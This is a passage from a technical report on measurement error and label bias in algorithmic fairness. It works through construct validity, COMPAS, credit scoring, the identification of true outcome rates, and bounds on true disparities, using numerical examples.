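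This flexibility means that a college could describe almost any inequality as a measurement error, and almost any preference as a correction, by choosing an early enough starting point. It would then be presenting a moral choice as a technical one. The legal distinction that Weerts and colleagues draw is useful only if the institution can defend its construct independently.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes a similar choice by an employer that wants personable sales staff but might define a good employee by sales figures, because these are easier to monitor. Suppose women handle customers as well as men do but get poorer sales territories. Their lower sales are a true difference if the construct is revenue, but a recording error if it is skill with customers. Zhang and colleagues' "desert decision", the decision a person deserves, is also a construct that somebody has to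 choose.

Institutions sometimes remove accurate information on purpose. American credit reports drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years, depending on the type. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a moral decision about how lenders ought to judge people. The deletion makes the report a less complete record of someone's debts, but it isn't a measurement error if the construct is the person's standing after a fresh start.

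### Reliability and validity

Once an institution has chosen a construct, it has to check whether its measure captures that construct. Jacobs and Wallach bring two concepts from the social sciences to this task. The first, construct reliability, is the extent to which similar inputs give similar measurements. One form of it, test–retest reliability, requires the result to stay the same over time if the construct has not changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

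Construct validity is the extent to which measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to statistical precision and validity to the absence of statistical bias. A measure can be reliable without being valid. A count of arrests, for example, may come out the same however often a clerk repeats it and still be a poor measure of offending. Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

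| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant to the construct, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Do the measurements agree with validated measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they also reflect some other construct? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that the measure leaves out? |
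| Hypothesis validity | Do they support substantial hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? |

No single aspect of validity is enough to show that a measure is valid. COMPAS risk scores, for example, would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime. That agreement would be poor evidence of validity because the tools share a flaw.

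### Three validity tests for creditworthiness

The *Michigan Law Review* article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* defines creditworthiness as the likelihood that a person will repay debts. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that a model might predict loan default instead of creditworthiness. Lenders take past defaults and repayments from credit files.

Credit files have problems with content validity. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the files may cover only loans from formal institutions, while immigrant communities have historically used informal lending more. Someone who has repaid ten loans from relatives and missed one bank payment may have only the missed payment on file. The Minneapolis Fed's *Credit scoring and the credit-underserved population* warns that files with few entries may contain only negative information. More than 32 million American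 adults lack an adequate credit report, according to *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, and lenders generally presume that they are not creditworthy.

Discriminant validity is doubtful because default also depends on the terms of the loan. A borrower who can afford $200 a month will repay a loan that costs $180 a month and default on one that costs $260. Demos, an American policy research group, reports that African Americans and Latinos are more likely to have low credit scores and to be offered expensive loans, which may lead to more defaults. If so, part of the difference in default rates is due to the price of credit. To measure that part, researchers would have to compare similar borrowers on different terms. The correlation between race and credit scores is not enough, because historical injustice may also have caused real differences in people's ability to repay.

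Credit scores have consequences beyond lending because landlords, utility companies and employers use them too. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* describes how people without scores often turn to costly lenders that do not help them build one. For people with low scores, the process that Demos describes could form a loop in which a low score leads to an expensive loan, the loan leads to a default, and the default lowers the score further. The default is real even if the original score was wrong, so a recording error can become a true difference that perfect recording later would not remove.

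Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people should not use a measure in a context where its consequences would compromise their values. A credit score could therefore be acceptable for setting a loan limit but not for choosing a cashier.

### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness itself is an unobservable construct and that it is essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Their example is the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk more often. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

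Angwin and colleagues compared the errors that defendants in each group suffered, while Northpointe compared what a high-risk label meant in each group. These two standards generally conflict when recorded rates differ between groups, and mathematics cannot determine which matters more. Jacobs and Wallach consider this a disagreement about values, and warn that presenting it as technical excludes the people the system affects. Green and Hu similarly argue that designing such tools for high-stakes settings should depend as much on democratic deliberation as on technical analysis.

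This account explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. Both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending, and people who agree about what fairness requires can still disagree about how well arrests measure crime, a disagreement that evidence can help settle.

### Constructs with no clear true value

So far, this report has assumed that there is a true value, which may be recorded wrongly. A true value plainly exists for diabetes, but it may not for creditworthiness, merit or the "toxicity" of an online comment. If it doesn't, a miss rate has no meaning. *Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao, 2023) describes a long dispute among measurement theorists over this point. Some hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists. The psychometrician Michael Kane replies that "talk of Truth seems hollow" in many testing situations.

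Zhao gives two reasons for doubt. If people can learn about a construct only by measuring it, they have nothing independent to check the measurements against. And if two measures disagree, it is often unclear whether one is inaccurate or whether they measure different constructs. Credit poses a further difficulty because institutions help to create what they measure. Kiviat (2019) writes that American credit scoring depends on a social infrastructure that took generations to build. It is not obvious that people had a creditworthiness to measure before that infrastructure existed.

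Zhao responds by first asking whether a measure is valid in practice, and supposes that the construct exists only where this is scientifically useful. Larroulet Philippi, a philosopher of science, argues that no account of validity succeeds without referring to the purpose of the measurement. An example in Zhao's article supports this view. If students who hope to study medicine drop humanities courses to improve their science scores on an admissions test, the test may become less useful for selecting good medical students. It is easier to say that the test has become less suitable for its purpose than to identify a change in how it represents some fixed inner attribute.

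Isaac's *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* accepts that measurement involves feedback processes but argues that this is compatible with a form of realism. Fairness researchers need not settle the general question of realism if they can define the true outcome narrowly enough. For example, "creditworthy" could mean that an applicant would repay a particular loan, on stated terms, within three years. Whether a borrower does so is a fact that a file can misstate, even though banks and courts created the conditions for repayment. This definition leaves out much of what people mean by creditworthiness, and it still requires an assumption about applicants who never got the loan.

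One could define a comment's toxicity narrowly as the share of readers in a named population who would find it abusive. A small or unrepresentative panel of annotators could then get this share wrong. But someone has to choose the population, and groups may disagree about whose judgement should count. If they cannot agree on any definition, calling the labels biased has no precise meaning, and the remaining question is whether to use them for the decision.

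## When the true rates can be recovered from the record

Statisticians call a quantity identified when the distribution of the recorded data, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. The definition ignores sampling error. Even if an analyst knew every recorded rate exactly, many different true rates might still be possible, in which case the true rates are not identified. This is normal, because records alone contain no information about the cases they miss.

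### Three explanations for one pair of rates

Suppose that the clinic's files show diabetes in 16 per cent of Group 1 and 10 per cent of Group 2, and that no healthy patient has a diagnosis of diabetes. At least three explanations fit these rates.

| Explanation | True rates | Share of ill patients diagnosed | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recording | 16% and 10% | 100% and 100% | 6 points |
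| Unequal diagnosis | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% | None |
| Equal diagnosis | 20% and 12.5% | 80% and 80% | 7.5 points |

In every row, the true rate times the share diagnosed gives 16 per cent for Group 1 and 10 per cent for Group 2, but the practical consequences differ. If diagnosis is unequal, there is no gap in illness, and Group 2 needs better access to testing. If diagnosis is equal but incomplete, both groups have undiagnosed patients, and the gap in illness is wider than the recorded gap.

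Collecting more files of the same kind would make the recorded rates more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right, because any possible set of files has the same probability under all three. An analyst who at first thought unequal diagnosis twice as likely as perfect recording should still think so after reading a million files.

Underdiagnosis can be much worse in practice than in the clinic example. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) gives the example of intimate partner violence, where clinicians diagnose only an estimated 25 per cent of true cases and the share varies between racial groups.

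### What can break the tie

| Extra information | What it requires | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| A validation sample | Accurate true outcomes for a random sample of each group, including people on file as healthy | True rates and error rates |
| Known error rates | Rates for each group that also hold in the new data | True rates |
| An equality assumption | Some part of the construct model or observation model that really is the same in both groups | Often only the ratio between the true rates |
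| An auxiliary variable | A variable that predicts the true outcome but has no effect on recording errors | True rates and error rates, given other assumptions |
| Several proxies | Errors that are independent once the true outcome is fixed, and at least one proxy without group bias | The difference between groups in the construct |

A validation sample is the most direct of these. Suppose the clinic gives an accurate blood test to 200 randomly chosen undiagnosed patients in each group. Under perfect recording, it should find no diabetes. Under unequal diagnosis, it should find about 10 cases in Group 1 and 22 in Group 2, and under equal diagnosis about 10 and 6. A few hundred tests can therefore distinguish between these three explanations, which a million more files could not do. The choice of patients matters because volunteers who already feel unwell would make missed illness look too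 common, and retesting only diagnosed patients would reveal no missed cases. The result applies only to people who have a file.

Collecting such a sample is infeasible in many real settings, according to *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers instead look for signs of label bias without true outcomes. In the experiment with celebrity photographs, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* estimated label error rates from the corrupted data alone. The estimate for women was 3.1 per cent with none of the women's masks trimmed, 9.3 per cent with a quarter trimmed and 15.0 per cent with half trimmed, while the estimate for men stayed near 3 per cent. This audit pointed to the right group, but the paper treats the estimates as indicators of possible bias rather than measurements of the true error. It uses a small set of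 clean labels for direct confirmation.

With known error rates, an analyst can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-record rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-record rate).

If doctors miss 50 per cent of Group 2's cases, the group's true rate is 10 / 0.5 = 20 per cent. But the error rates used in this calculation usually come from another time or place. Suppose researchers measured a miss rate of 20 per cent at a hospital where most cases were severe. If Group 2's cases are mostly mild and its doctors miss half of them, an analyst who uses the hospital's figure will estimate a true rate of 12.5 per cent instead of 20. The analyst would then have adopted the equal-diagnosis explanation without any evidence for it.

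*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses a predictive model as the measuring instrument. Researchers estimate the model's true and false positive rates for each group from labelled data, then apply it to new data without labels. If only the groups' outcome rates have changed, the model's true and false positive rates stay the same. For example, if the model has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent for a group, and flags 24 per cent of that group in the new data, the group's estimated outcome rate is (24 − 10) / 0.7 = 20 per cent. This method recovers the true rate only if the original labels recorded true outcomes.

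### Equal risk given the same symptoms

Equality assumptions usually reveal less about the true rates. If the clinic assumes that doctors diagnose the same share of ill patients in both groups and make no false diagnoses, Group 1's true rate must be 1.6 times Group 2's. But true rates of 16 and 10 per cent, 20 and 12.5 per cent, and 32 and 20 per cent all fit that ratio. If the clinic instead assumes that illness is equally common in both groups, the gap is zero by assumption, but the shared rate could still be 20 or 40 per cent.

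Shanmugam and Pierson's method also recovers a ratio, from an assumption about patients with the same symptoms. They assume that:

- no healthy patient has a diagnosis;
- within a group, every ill patient has the same chance of diagnosis;
- patients with the same symptoms have the same risk of illness, whatever their group.

The recorded risk of a patient with symptoms x in group a is then

P(Y = 1 ∣ x, a) = P(Y\* = 1 ∣ x) × c_a,

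where c_a is the share of ill patients in the group whom doctors diagnose. Suppose a quarter of each group at the clinic has a certain symptom.

| | Diagnosed in Group 1 | Diagnosed in Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 40% | 25% |
| Patients without it | 8% | 5% |
| All patients | 16% | 10% |

Patients in Group 1 are 1.6 times as likely to have a diagnosis as patients in Group 2 with the same symptoms. If patients with the same symptoms have the same risk of illness in both groups, the whole difference must come from diagnosis. The symptoms are equally common in both groups, so the illness is too.

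The level of illness remains unknown, because doubling every risk and halving every chance of diagnosis leaves the files unchanged. For example, suppose the risks are 50 per cent with the symptom and 10 per cent without it, 20 per cent of each group is ill, and doctors diagnose 80 per cent of cases in one group and 50 per cent in the other. The files would be the same if the risks were 100 and 20 per cent, 40 per cent of each group were ill, and doctors diagnosed 40 and 25 per cent of cases.

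The assumptions imply that the ratio of 1.6 is the same for every pattern of symptoms, which an analyst can check. Shanmugam and Pierson therefore recommend comparing their model with one that lets symptoms and group interact freely, and checking calibration within each group. If the freer model fits clearly better, at least one assumption is false. A good fit for the restricted model is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, because the figures in the table would be the same if the files were perfect and Group 2's risk really were lower by the same factor at every level of symptoms.

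The assumption that people with the same symptoms are at equal risk in every group, which Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", may not hold, because the same bruise might result from violence more often in one group than in another. If the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common, the method understates the disparity, so its estimate is still a lower bound. The assumption about diagnosis is also doubtful wherever doctors recognise severe cases more easily than mild ones.

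Shanmugam and Pierson tested the method on real hospital visits with simulated illness, where it estimated the ratio more consistently than earlier methods. They then applied it to recorded partner violence and found higher rates among unmarried patients and racial minorities, in line with earlier research. Those estimates describe only patients who came to an emergency department and were admitted to hospital.

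### The desert decision theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that an auxiliary variable can identify the true rates if two other assumptions hold. Their Y\* is the decision a person deserves for their actions, efforts or abilities, so an error in the record is an unfair decision. A miss, where someone who deserved a favourable decision didn't get it, is discrimination, and a false record, where someone got one they didn't deserve, is preferential treatment.

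Let Z be a yes-or-no auxiliary variable, such as whether a job applicant has a relevant certificate, and let X be the other relevant features. For a fixed X, there are four kinds of people, since each of two groups contains people with and without the certificate. Each kind has its own rates of deserving a favourable decision, of discrimination and of preferential treatment, which makes twelve unknowns. There are only four equations, one for each kind's recorded rate of favourable decisions. Each assumption removes some of the unknowns.

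| Assumption | What it says | Unknowns left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal desert | People with the same X and Z are equally likely to deserve a favourable decision, whatever their group: Y\* ⊥ A ∣ X, Z | 10 |
| One-sided errors | Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an undeserved favourable decision, and nobody in the advantaged group misses a deserved one | 6 |
| Neutral auxiliary variable | Z helps to predict Y\* but has no effect on errors: Z ⊥ Y ∣ A, X, Y\* | 4 |

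The four remaining unknowns are the desert rates without and with the certificate, p\*₀ and p\*₁, the rate of discrimination against the disadvantaged group, m, and the rate of preferential treatment of the advantaged group, f. Let u₀ and u₁ be the recorded rates of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group, without and with the certificate, and v₀ and v₁ the same rates in the advantaged group. Then

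u₀ = (1 − m) × p\*₀

u₁ = (1 − m) × p\*₁

v₀ = p\*₀ + f × (1 − p\*₀)

v₁ = p\*₁ + f × (1 − p\*₁).

Division removes the two error rates. In the disadvantaged group, discrimination reduces both recorded rates by the same factor, so u₁ / u₀ equals p\*₁ / p\*₀. In the advantaged group, preferential treatment reduces both rates of unfavourable decisions by the same factor, so (1 − v₁) / (1 − v₀) equals (1 − p\*₁) / (1 − p\*₀). These are two equations with two unknowns, and their only solution is

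p\*_z = u_z × (v₁ − v₀) / (u₁ × (1 − v₀) − u₀ × (1 − v₁)),

where z is 0 or 1.

For example, suppose 30 per cent of applicants without the certificate and 60 per cent of those with it deserve an interview. Employers turn down 25 per cent of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and interview 10 per cent of undeserving ones in the advantaged group. The recorded rates are then 0.225 and 0.45 in the disadvantaged group, and 0.37 and 0.64 in the advantaged group. An analyst who knows only these four numbers can calculate

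p\*₀ = 0.225 × 0.27 / (0.45 × 0.63 − 0.225 × 0.36) = 0.06075 / 0.2025 = 0.3

p\*₁ = 0.45 × 0.27 / 0.2025 = 0.6.

Discrimination follows as 1 − 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.25, and preferential treatment as (0.37 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.1.

### What the data can and cannot test

The three assumptions have testable implications. For every X, the advantaged group must have recorded rates at least as high as the disadvantaged group's, both with and without the certificate. The certificate must also change both groups' recorded rates in the same direction. If any of these conditions fails, at least one assumption is false.

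Zhang and colleagues stress that passing these tests doesn't confirm the assumptions. The four rates in the example pass, but they also fit other explanations.

| Account | Desert rates, disadvantaged group | Desert rates, advantaged group | Discrimination | Preferential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal desert | 30% and 60% | 30% and 60% | 25% | 10% |
| A real difference of 10 points | 27% and 54% | 37% and 64% | 17% | None |
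| Fair decisions | 22.5% and 45% | 37% and 64% | None | None |

The last row again represents perfect recording. The equal desert assumption rules it out, which no amount of data on the same variables could do. Zhang and colleagues provide a version of their formula in which the analyst sets the real difference between the groups in advance. Entering the differences from the second and third rows reproduces those rows. A bank and its critics could use this version to see how much their disagreement about applicants changes the estimated discrimination.

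The formula is still approximately correct when errors are not quite all one-sided. If employers also interviewed 5 per cent of undeserving applicants in the disadvantaged group, it would give desert rates of about 35 and 63 per cent instead of 30 and 60. In simulations with 2,000 people, Zhang and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share of unfair decisions contained the true value 95 per cent of the time when all the assumptions held. This coverage fell to 85 per cent with errors of 10 per cent in the directions the assumption excludes. A larger sample lowered it slightly further, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

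### Callbacks for fictitious applicants

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a field experiment. In 2001 and 2002, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, to which they had randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 4.7).

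The desert decision is whether the applicant deserved a callback given the résumé's job-relevant contents. The auxiliary variable is résumé quality, which the experimenters had classified as high or low. The other features include education, experience, skills, city and occupation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61 per cent of all decisions were unfair, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 per cent.

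That estimate is almost exactly half of the raw gap, as the equations imply. Under equal desert and one-sided errors, the gap in callbacks is the share of applicants with Black-sounding names who lose a deserved callback plus the share of applicants with white-sounding names who gain an undeserved one. Each kind of name appears on half of the résumés, so the overall share of unfair decisions is half of that sum, or 1.6 per cent. This figure doesn't require the auxiliary variable, résumé quality, which is used to divide the unfairness into discrimination and preferential treatment and to show where each occurs.

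The estimates suggest discrimination. Preferential treatment was close to zero for almost every applicant. Discrimination was also close to zero for many, but it was around 60 per cent for about 100 to 200 applicants. Nearly all of these had applied to be sales representatives. Zhang and colleagues note that this fits theories in which discrimination is more likely in jobs with a lot of customer contact.

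The estimated desert rule would also select different applicants from a standard model trained on the recorded callbacks. When Zhang and colleagues used the desert rule to select as many résumés as employers had called back, the standard model rejected 65 per cent of the selected résumés with Black-sounding names. Nobody knows which of these fictitious applicants deserved a callback, so this figure shows only how far the two rules differ.

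The weakest assumption in this application is that résumé quality is neutral. Zhang and colleagues defend it on the grounds that employers never saw the quality classification. But a classification that employers never saw can help predict who deserved a callback only if it stands in for something on the résumé that the other features leave out. That could be an e-mail address, which 92 per cent of the higher-quality résumés had, compared with 3 per cent of the others. It is far from clear that having an e-mail address makes someone more deserving of an interview, and employers could see it, so it may have affected how they treated applicants with different names.

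The raw callback rates also give some reason for doubt.

| Résumé quality | Callbacks, white-sounding names | Callbacks, Black-sounding names | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8.5% | 6.2% | 27% |
| Higher | 10.8% | 6.7% | 38% |

If preferential treatment is close to zero, the shortfall is the rate of discrimination, and it should not change with a neutral auxiliary variable. The shortfall was larger for better résumés. This comparison ignores the other features, and with so few callbacks the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the assumption.

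Equal desert is an unusually safe assumption in this experiment because the researchers assigned the names at random. In a bank's or employer's own files, it would be at least as doubtful as neutrality. Two applicants with the same recorded income may differ in savings, and if savings also differ between the groups, the method will count part of that difference as discrimination.

### Why several proxies still need an anchor

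When no single record is reliable, researchers can combine several. Suppose that health is a continuous quantity with a variance of 1, and that three standardized measures of it are related only through health. The correlation between two measures is then the product of their loadings, where a measure's loading is how strongly it depends on health. If the correlations are 0.48 (first and second measures), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third), the squared loading of the first measure is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The other two loadings are 0.6 and 0.5. An analyst can therefore learn how reliable each measure is without observing health.

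Learning how much the groups differ is harder. For measure j in group a,

average of measure = constant + loading × average health + group bias.

Suppose Group 2's averages on the three measures are lower by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. If the measures have no group bias, Group 2's average health is lower by 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the groups could instead be equally healthy, with all three measures biased by those amounts. Agreement between the measures is no evidence against this, because a common cause can bias them all. For example, patients who see doctors less often may have lower costs, fewer diagnoses and fewer prescriptions, even if they are just as ill.

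One unbiased measure, or anchor, resolves the ambiguity. If the analyst knows that the measure with a loading of 0.8 has no group bias, the difference in health must be 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. The analyst can then calculate the bias of every other measure.

### Eight measures of health

*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to American patient data. A health risk model had used medical costs as its label, although less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The paper instead treated health as an unobserved variable with eight proxies: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, and clinical measures of blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol.

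In their structural equation model, features from one year, including race, predict health in the next, and race has no direct effect on any proxy. After fitting the model to half of the patients, the researchers computed risk scores for the other half as if everyone were Black, so that two patients who differed only in race would get the same score. They compared these scores with two scores based on costs.

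| Risk score | Difference in chronic conditions between white and Black patients with the same score |
|---|---|
| Predicts costs | 0.96 fewer in white patients |
| Predicts costs, with race held fixed | 0.58 fewer |
| Predicts unobserved health, with race held fixed | 0.05 fewer |

The last difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Holding race fixed did not eliminate the difference while costs were still the label, but using all eight proxies removed most of what remained.

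The comparison is less independent than it looks, because the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight proxies. Boeschoten and colleagues also tested each proxy for group bias by allowing race to affect it directly. They estimated that, between equally healthy patients, costs were about 22 per cent higher for white patients than for Black patients, and that the number of chronic conditions, which they had used to judge the scores, also differed by about 0.45 between the two groups.

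All eight proxies showed statistically significant group bias, although it was small for kidney function and avoidable costs. Each test let one proxy be biased and treated the other seven as unbiased, so the eight results cannot all be exactly right. The estimate for costs is plausible because it agrees with what researchers know about access to care. To treat that estimate as a measurement, they would need an independent reason to trust at least one of the other proxies, such as a laboratory test that everyone had taken under the same conditions.

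### Preserving or equalising group differences

A measurement model can also erase a real difference between groups. *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) compares two ways of building health and cost scores from several measures. One uses the same constants, loadings and error terms for everybody, so a group with higher average measurements gets a higher average score. The other estimates these separately for each group, which puts each group on its own scale and removes the difference in averages.

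Choosing between a shared scale and separate scales is much like choosing between the clinic's explanations. Using a shared scale means assuming that the measures work the same way in both groups, as in equal diagnosis. Using separate scales means attributing the whole difference in averages to measurement, as in unequal diagnosis with equal illness, which will hide the difference in illness if Group 2 really is sicker.

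In simulations of 1,000 people, Kraus and Kern varied how much the groups differed in medical costs. Risk scores that used costs on a shared scale stayed close to calibrated for both groups. With separate scales, calibration worsened as the difference grew, and prediction errors increased, especially for the smaller group when it made up about 15 per cent of the population. The simulated groups truly differed in costs and the measures worked identically in both, so the shared scale was correct by construction, and the results do not show that it is better in general. A simulation with equal groups and biased measures could have favoured separate scales.

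On the patient data, the two cost models fitted about equally well. The average squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the shared scale and 1.008 with separate ones. With the shared scale, Black and white patients with the same risk score had similar numbers of chronic diseases, but Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure. Kraus and Kern recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose a scale, rather than statistical fit alone. For a shared scale, that knowledge has to include a reason to believe that at least some of the measures treat the groups alike.

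### Satellite images as an anchor

Vishnubhatla and colleagues look for the anchor outside the process that produced the record. Their main example is an American database of disaster losses, in which counties with more capacity to collect data report damage more completely. Satellite images can show how much built-up land a flood covered, and they do not depend on a county's record-keeping.

In their basic model,

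recorded loss = true loss + k × B,

where B is 1 for counties with biased reporting and 0 for others, and k is the size of the bias. A neural network first summarises the physical damage using the satellite measures and background facts about each county, without seeing the recorded losses. A second network then attributes variation in recorded losses that the physical damage does not explain to B. Finally, the researchers match each county that seems biased with physically similar counties that do not, and average the differences in recorded losses to estimate k.

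They tested the method by adding known biases to data from two randomised trials. The ranges cover four versions of the model.

| Bias added | Estimate, job-training trial | Estimate, health-insurance trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 to 7.6 | 7.5 to 7.8 |

The estimates rise with the true bias, but they are too high when it is small and too low when it is large. Correcting the record with them would leave about a quarter of the largest bias in place. The researchers added the bias only to the outcome, so the proxies were free of it. The tests therefore show how well the method works when its central assumption holds, but not whether it holds for satellite images. The assumption would fail if, for instance, the images detected damage to large buildings more reliably than damage to mobile homes, and poorer counties had more mobile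 homes.

The mathematical argument for identification has a gap as well, because Vishnubhatla and colleagues treat the physical damage and the bias indicator as observed when the networks only estimate them. The matching step also compares counties only with each other. If every county left out the same share of its losses, physically similar counties would report similar figures, and the method would find no bias.

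## Bounds on the true disparity when it cannot be recovered

A clinic with no blood tests for undiagnosed patients, no reliable error rates and no unbiased measure of health cannot calculate the true gap in illness between its patient groups, but it can work out which gaps are possible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the observed data fit more than one value of it. Assumptions about the errors narrow the range of possible gaps, though often not to a single value.

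Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, distinguishes two ways to find the range. A partial identification analysis starts with the data and almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range. A sensitivity analysis starts with assumptions strong enough to give a single answer, then relaxes the doubtful ones. In fairness research, the doubtful assumption is usually that the record is accurate, so the analyst sets a limit on the error, reports every true disparity consistent with the record under that limit, and repeats this with larger limits.

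### From counts to an interval

Suppose again that the clinic has 1,000 patients in each group, with 160 diagnosed in Group 1 and 100 in Group 2, and that no healthy patient has a diagnosis. We don't know how many ill patients the doctors missed.

| Assumption about undiagnosed patients | True rate, Group 1 | True rate, Group 2 | Group 2's rate minus Group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% to 100% | 10% to 100% | −90 to +84 points |
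| At most 100 in each group | 16% to 26% | 10% to 20% | −16 to +4 points |
| At most 100 in each group, and at least as many in Group 2 as in Group 1 | 16% to 26% | 10% to 20% | −6 to +4 points |
| At most 50 in each group | 16% to 21% | 10% to 15% | −11 to −1 points |

If each group has at most 100 undiagnosed patients, the gap (Group 2 minus Group 1) is lowest when doctors missed 100 in Group 1 and none in Group 2 (10 − 26 = −16), and highest in the opposite case (20 − 16 = +4).

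A limit of 50 is enough to show that Group 2 is healthier, though not by how much. That conclusion holds as long as doctors missed fewer than 60 patients in Group 2, since 100 + 60 = 160. Disputing it means arguing that doctors missed at least 60, which is more than a third of the ill patients in that group.

### Hidden recidivists

Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell began this line of work in fairness research with *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, a reanalysis of the COMPAS risk scores. They assume that errors are one-sided, so that everyone with a recorded rearrest reoffended, but some people, whom they call "hidden recidivists", reoffended without being caught. To simplify the main analysis, they also assume that all hidden recidivists are white. They consider both assumptions implausible, and show in a supplement how to drop the second.

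The method works on any table of decisions and outcomes. The clinic's first model flagged 50 of 200 patients. Suppose ten of the 200 are ill but their files don't show it, and the model flagged *a* of these ten and missed the other *b*.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, according to the files | 30 | 10 |
| Healthy, according to the files | 20 | 140 |
| Truly ill | 30 + a | 10 + b |
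| Truly healthy | 20 − a | 140 − b |

The true error rates and precision are then

false positive rate = (20 − a) / 150

false negative rate = (10 + b) / 50

precision = (30 + a) / 50.

Each measure reaches its limits when the model flagged all ten hidden patients or none of them.

| Measure | In the files | If the model flagged all ten | If it flagged none |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
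| False negative rate | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 80% | 60% |

Nothing in the files rules out either extreme, so the false negative rate could be anywhere in a range of 20 percentage points, even though the hidden patients make up only 5 per cent of the group.

ProPublica found that white defendants had a lower false positive rate than Black defendants and a higher false negative rate. Some commentators attributed these gaps to the difference in rearrest rates and expected them to disappear if the groups reoffended equally often. Fogliato and colleagues show that counting white defendants who reoffended but were not rearrested could not narrow both gaps. The recorded false positive rate for white defendants was 23 per cent, and counting these hidden recidivists raises it only if fewer than 23 per cent of them had high-risk scores. The recorded false negative rate was 48 per cent,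 and counting them lowers it only if more than 52 per cent of them had high-risk scores. At least one gap must therefore widen, and both do if the share is between 23 and 52 per cent.

The defence of COMPAS, that its scores were calibrated for both groups, was also fragile. A standard statistical test would reject calibration if there were 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8 out of 10, where the groups' recorded reoffending rates already differed most. If at most 10 per cent of reoffenders at any score are hidden, the number needed rises to 30. In another test of calibration, the result could change if 4 per cent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and would change at about 7 per cent whatever their scores.

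A small amount of undetected reoffending can also make an apparent bias disappear. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. The score would pass the calibration test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended undetected and had suitable scores. That would mean police had missed only 6.9 per cent of white reoffenders.

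### Several biases at once

Fogliato and colleagues derived their bounds by hand for one kind of error. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, developed a procedure that covers several kinds, separately or together.

| Bias | Example | Measure of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy label bias | An employer uses performance reviews to measure the quality of employees | Share of people whose proxy differs from their true outcome |
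| Selection bias | A bank knows about repayment only for the people it lent to | Share of the population missing from the data |
| Extra-classificatory policy bias | A bank's interest rates affect who repays | Average effect of the policy on the outcome |

The analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For example, arrows might run from both reoffending and race to rearrest. The analyst then sets limits on the size of the bias and adds any other assumptions. A computer finds the smallest and largest values a fairness measure can take across all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and these assumptions. This search is feasible because group, outcome and decision each have only a few possible values, so one can determine another in only a finite number of ways.

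On the COMPAS data, the procedure reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' bounds. Fawkes and colleagues then added the assumption that, among true reoffenders in the same group, the chance of rearrest is unrelated to the risk score. Under this assumption, the true false negative rate equals the recorded one, however many reoffenders are hidden. In the clinic example, the equivalent assumption is that the model flags 75 per cent of hidden patients, the same share as for diagnosed patients. With ten hidden patients, the false negative rate is then exactly 25 per cent, the false positive rate is 8.3 per cent and precision is 75 per cent.

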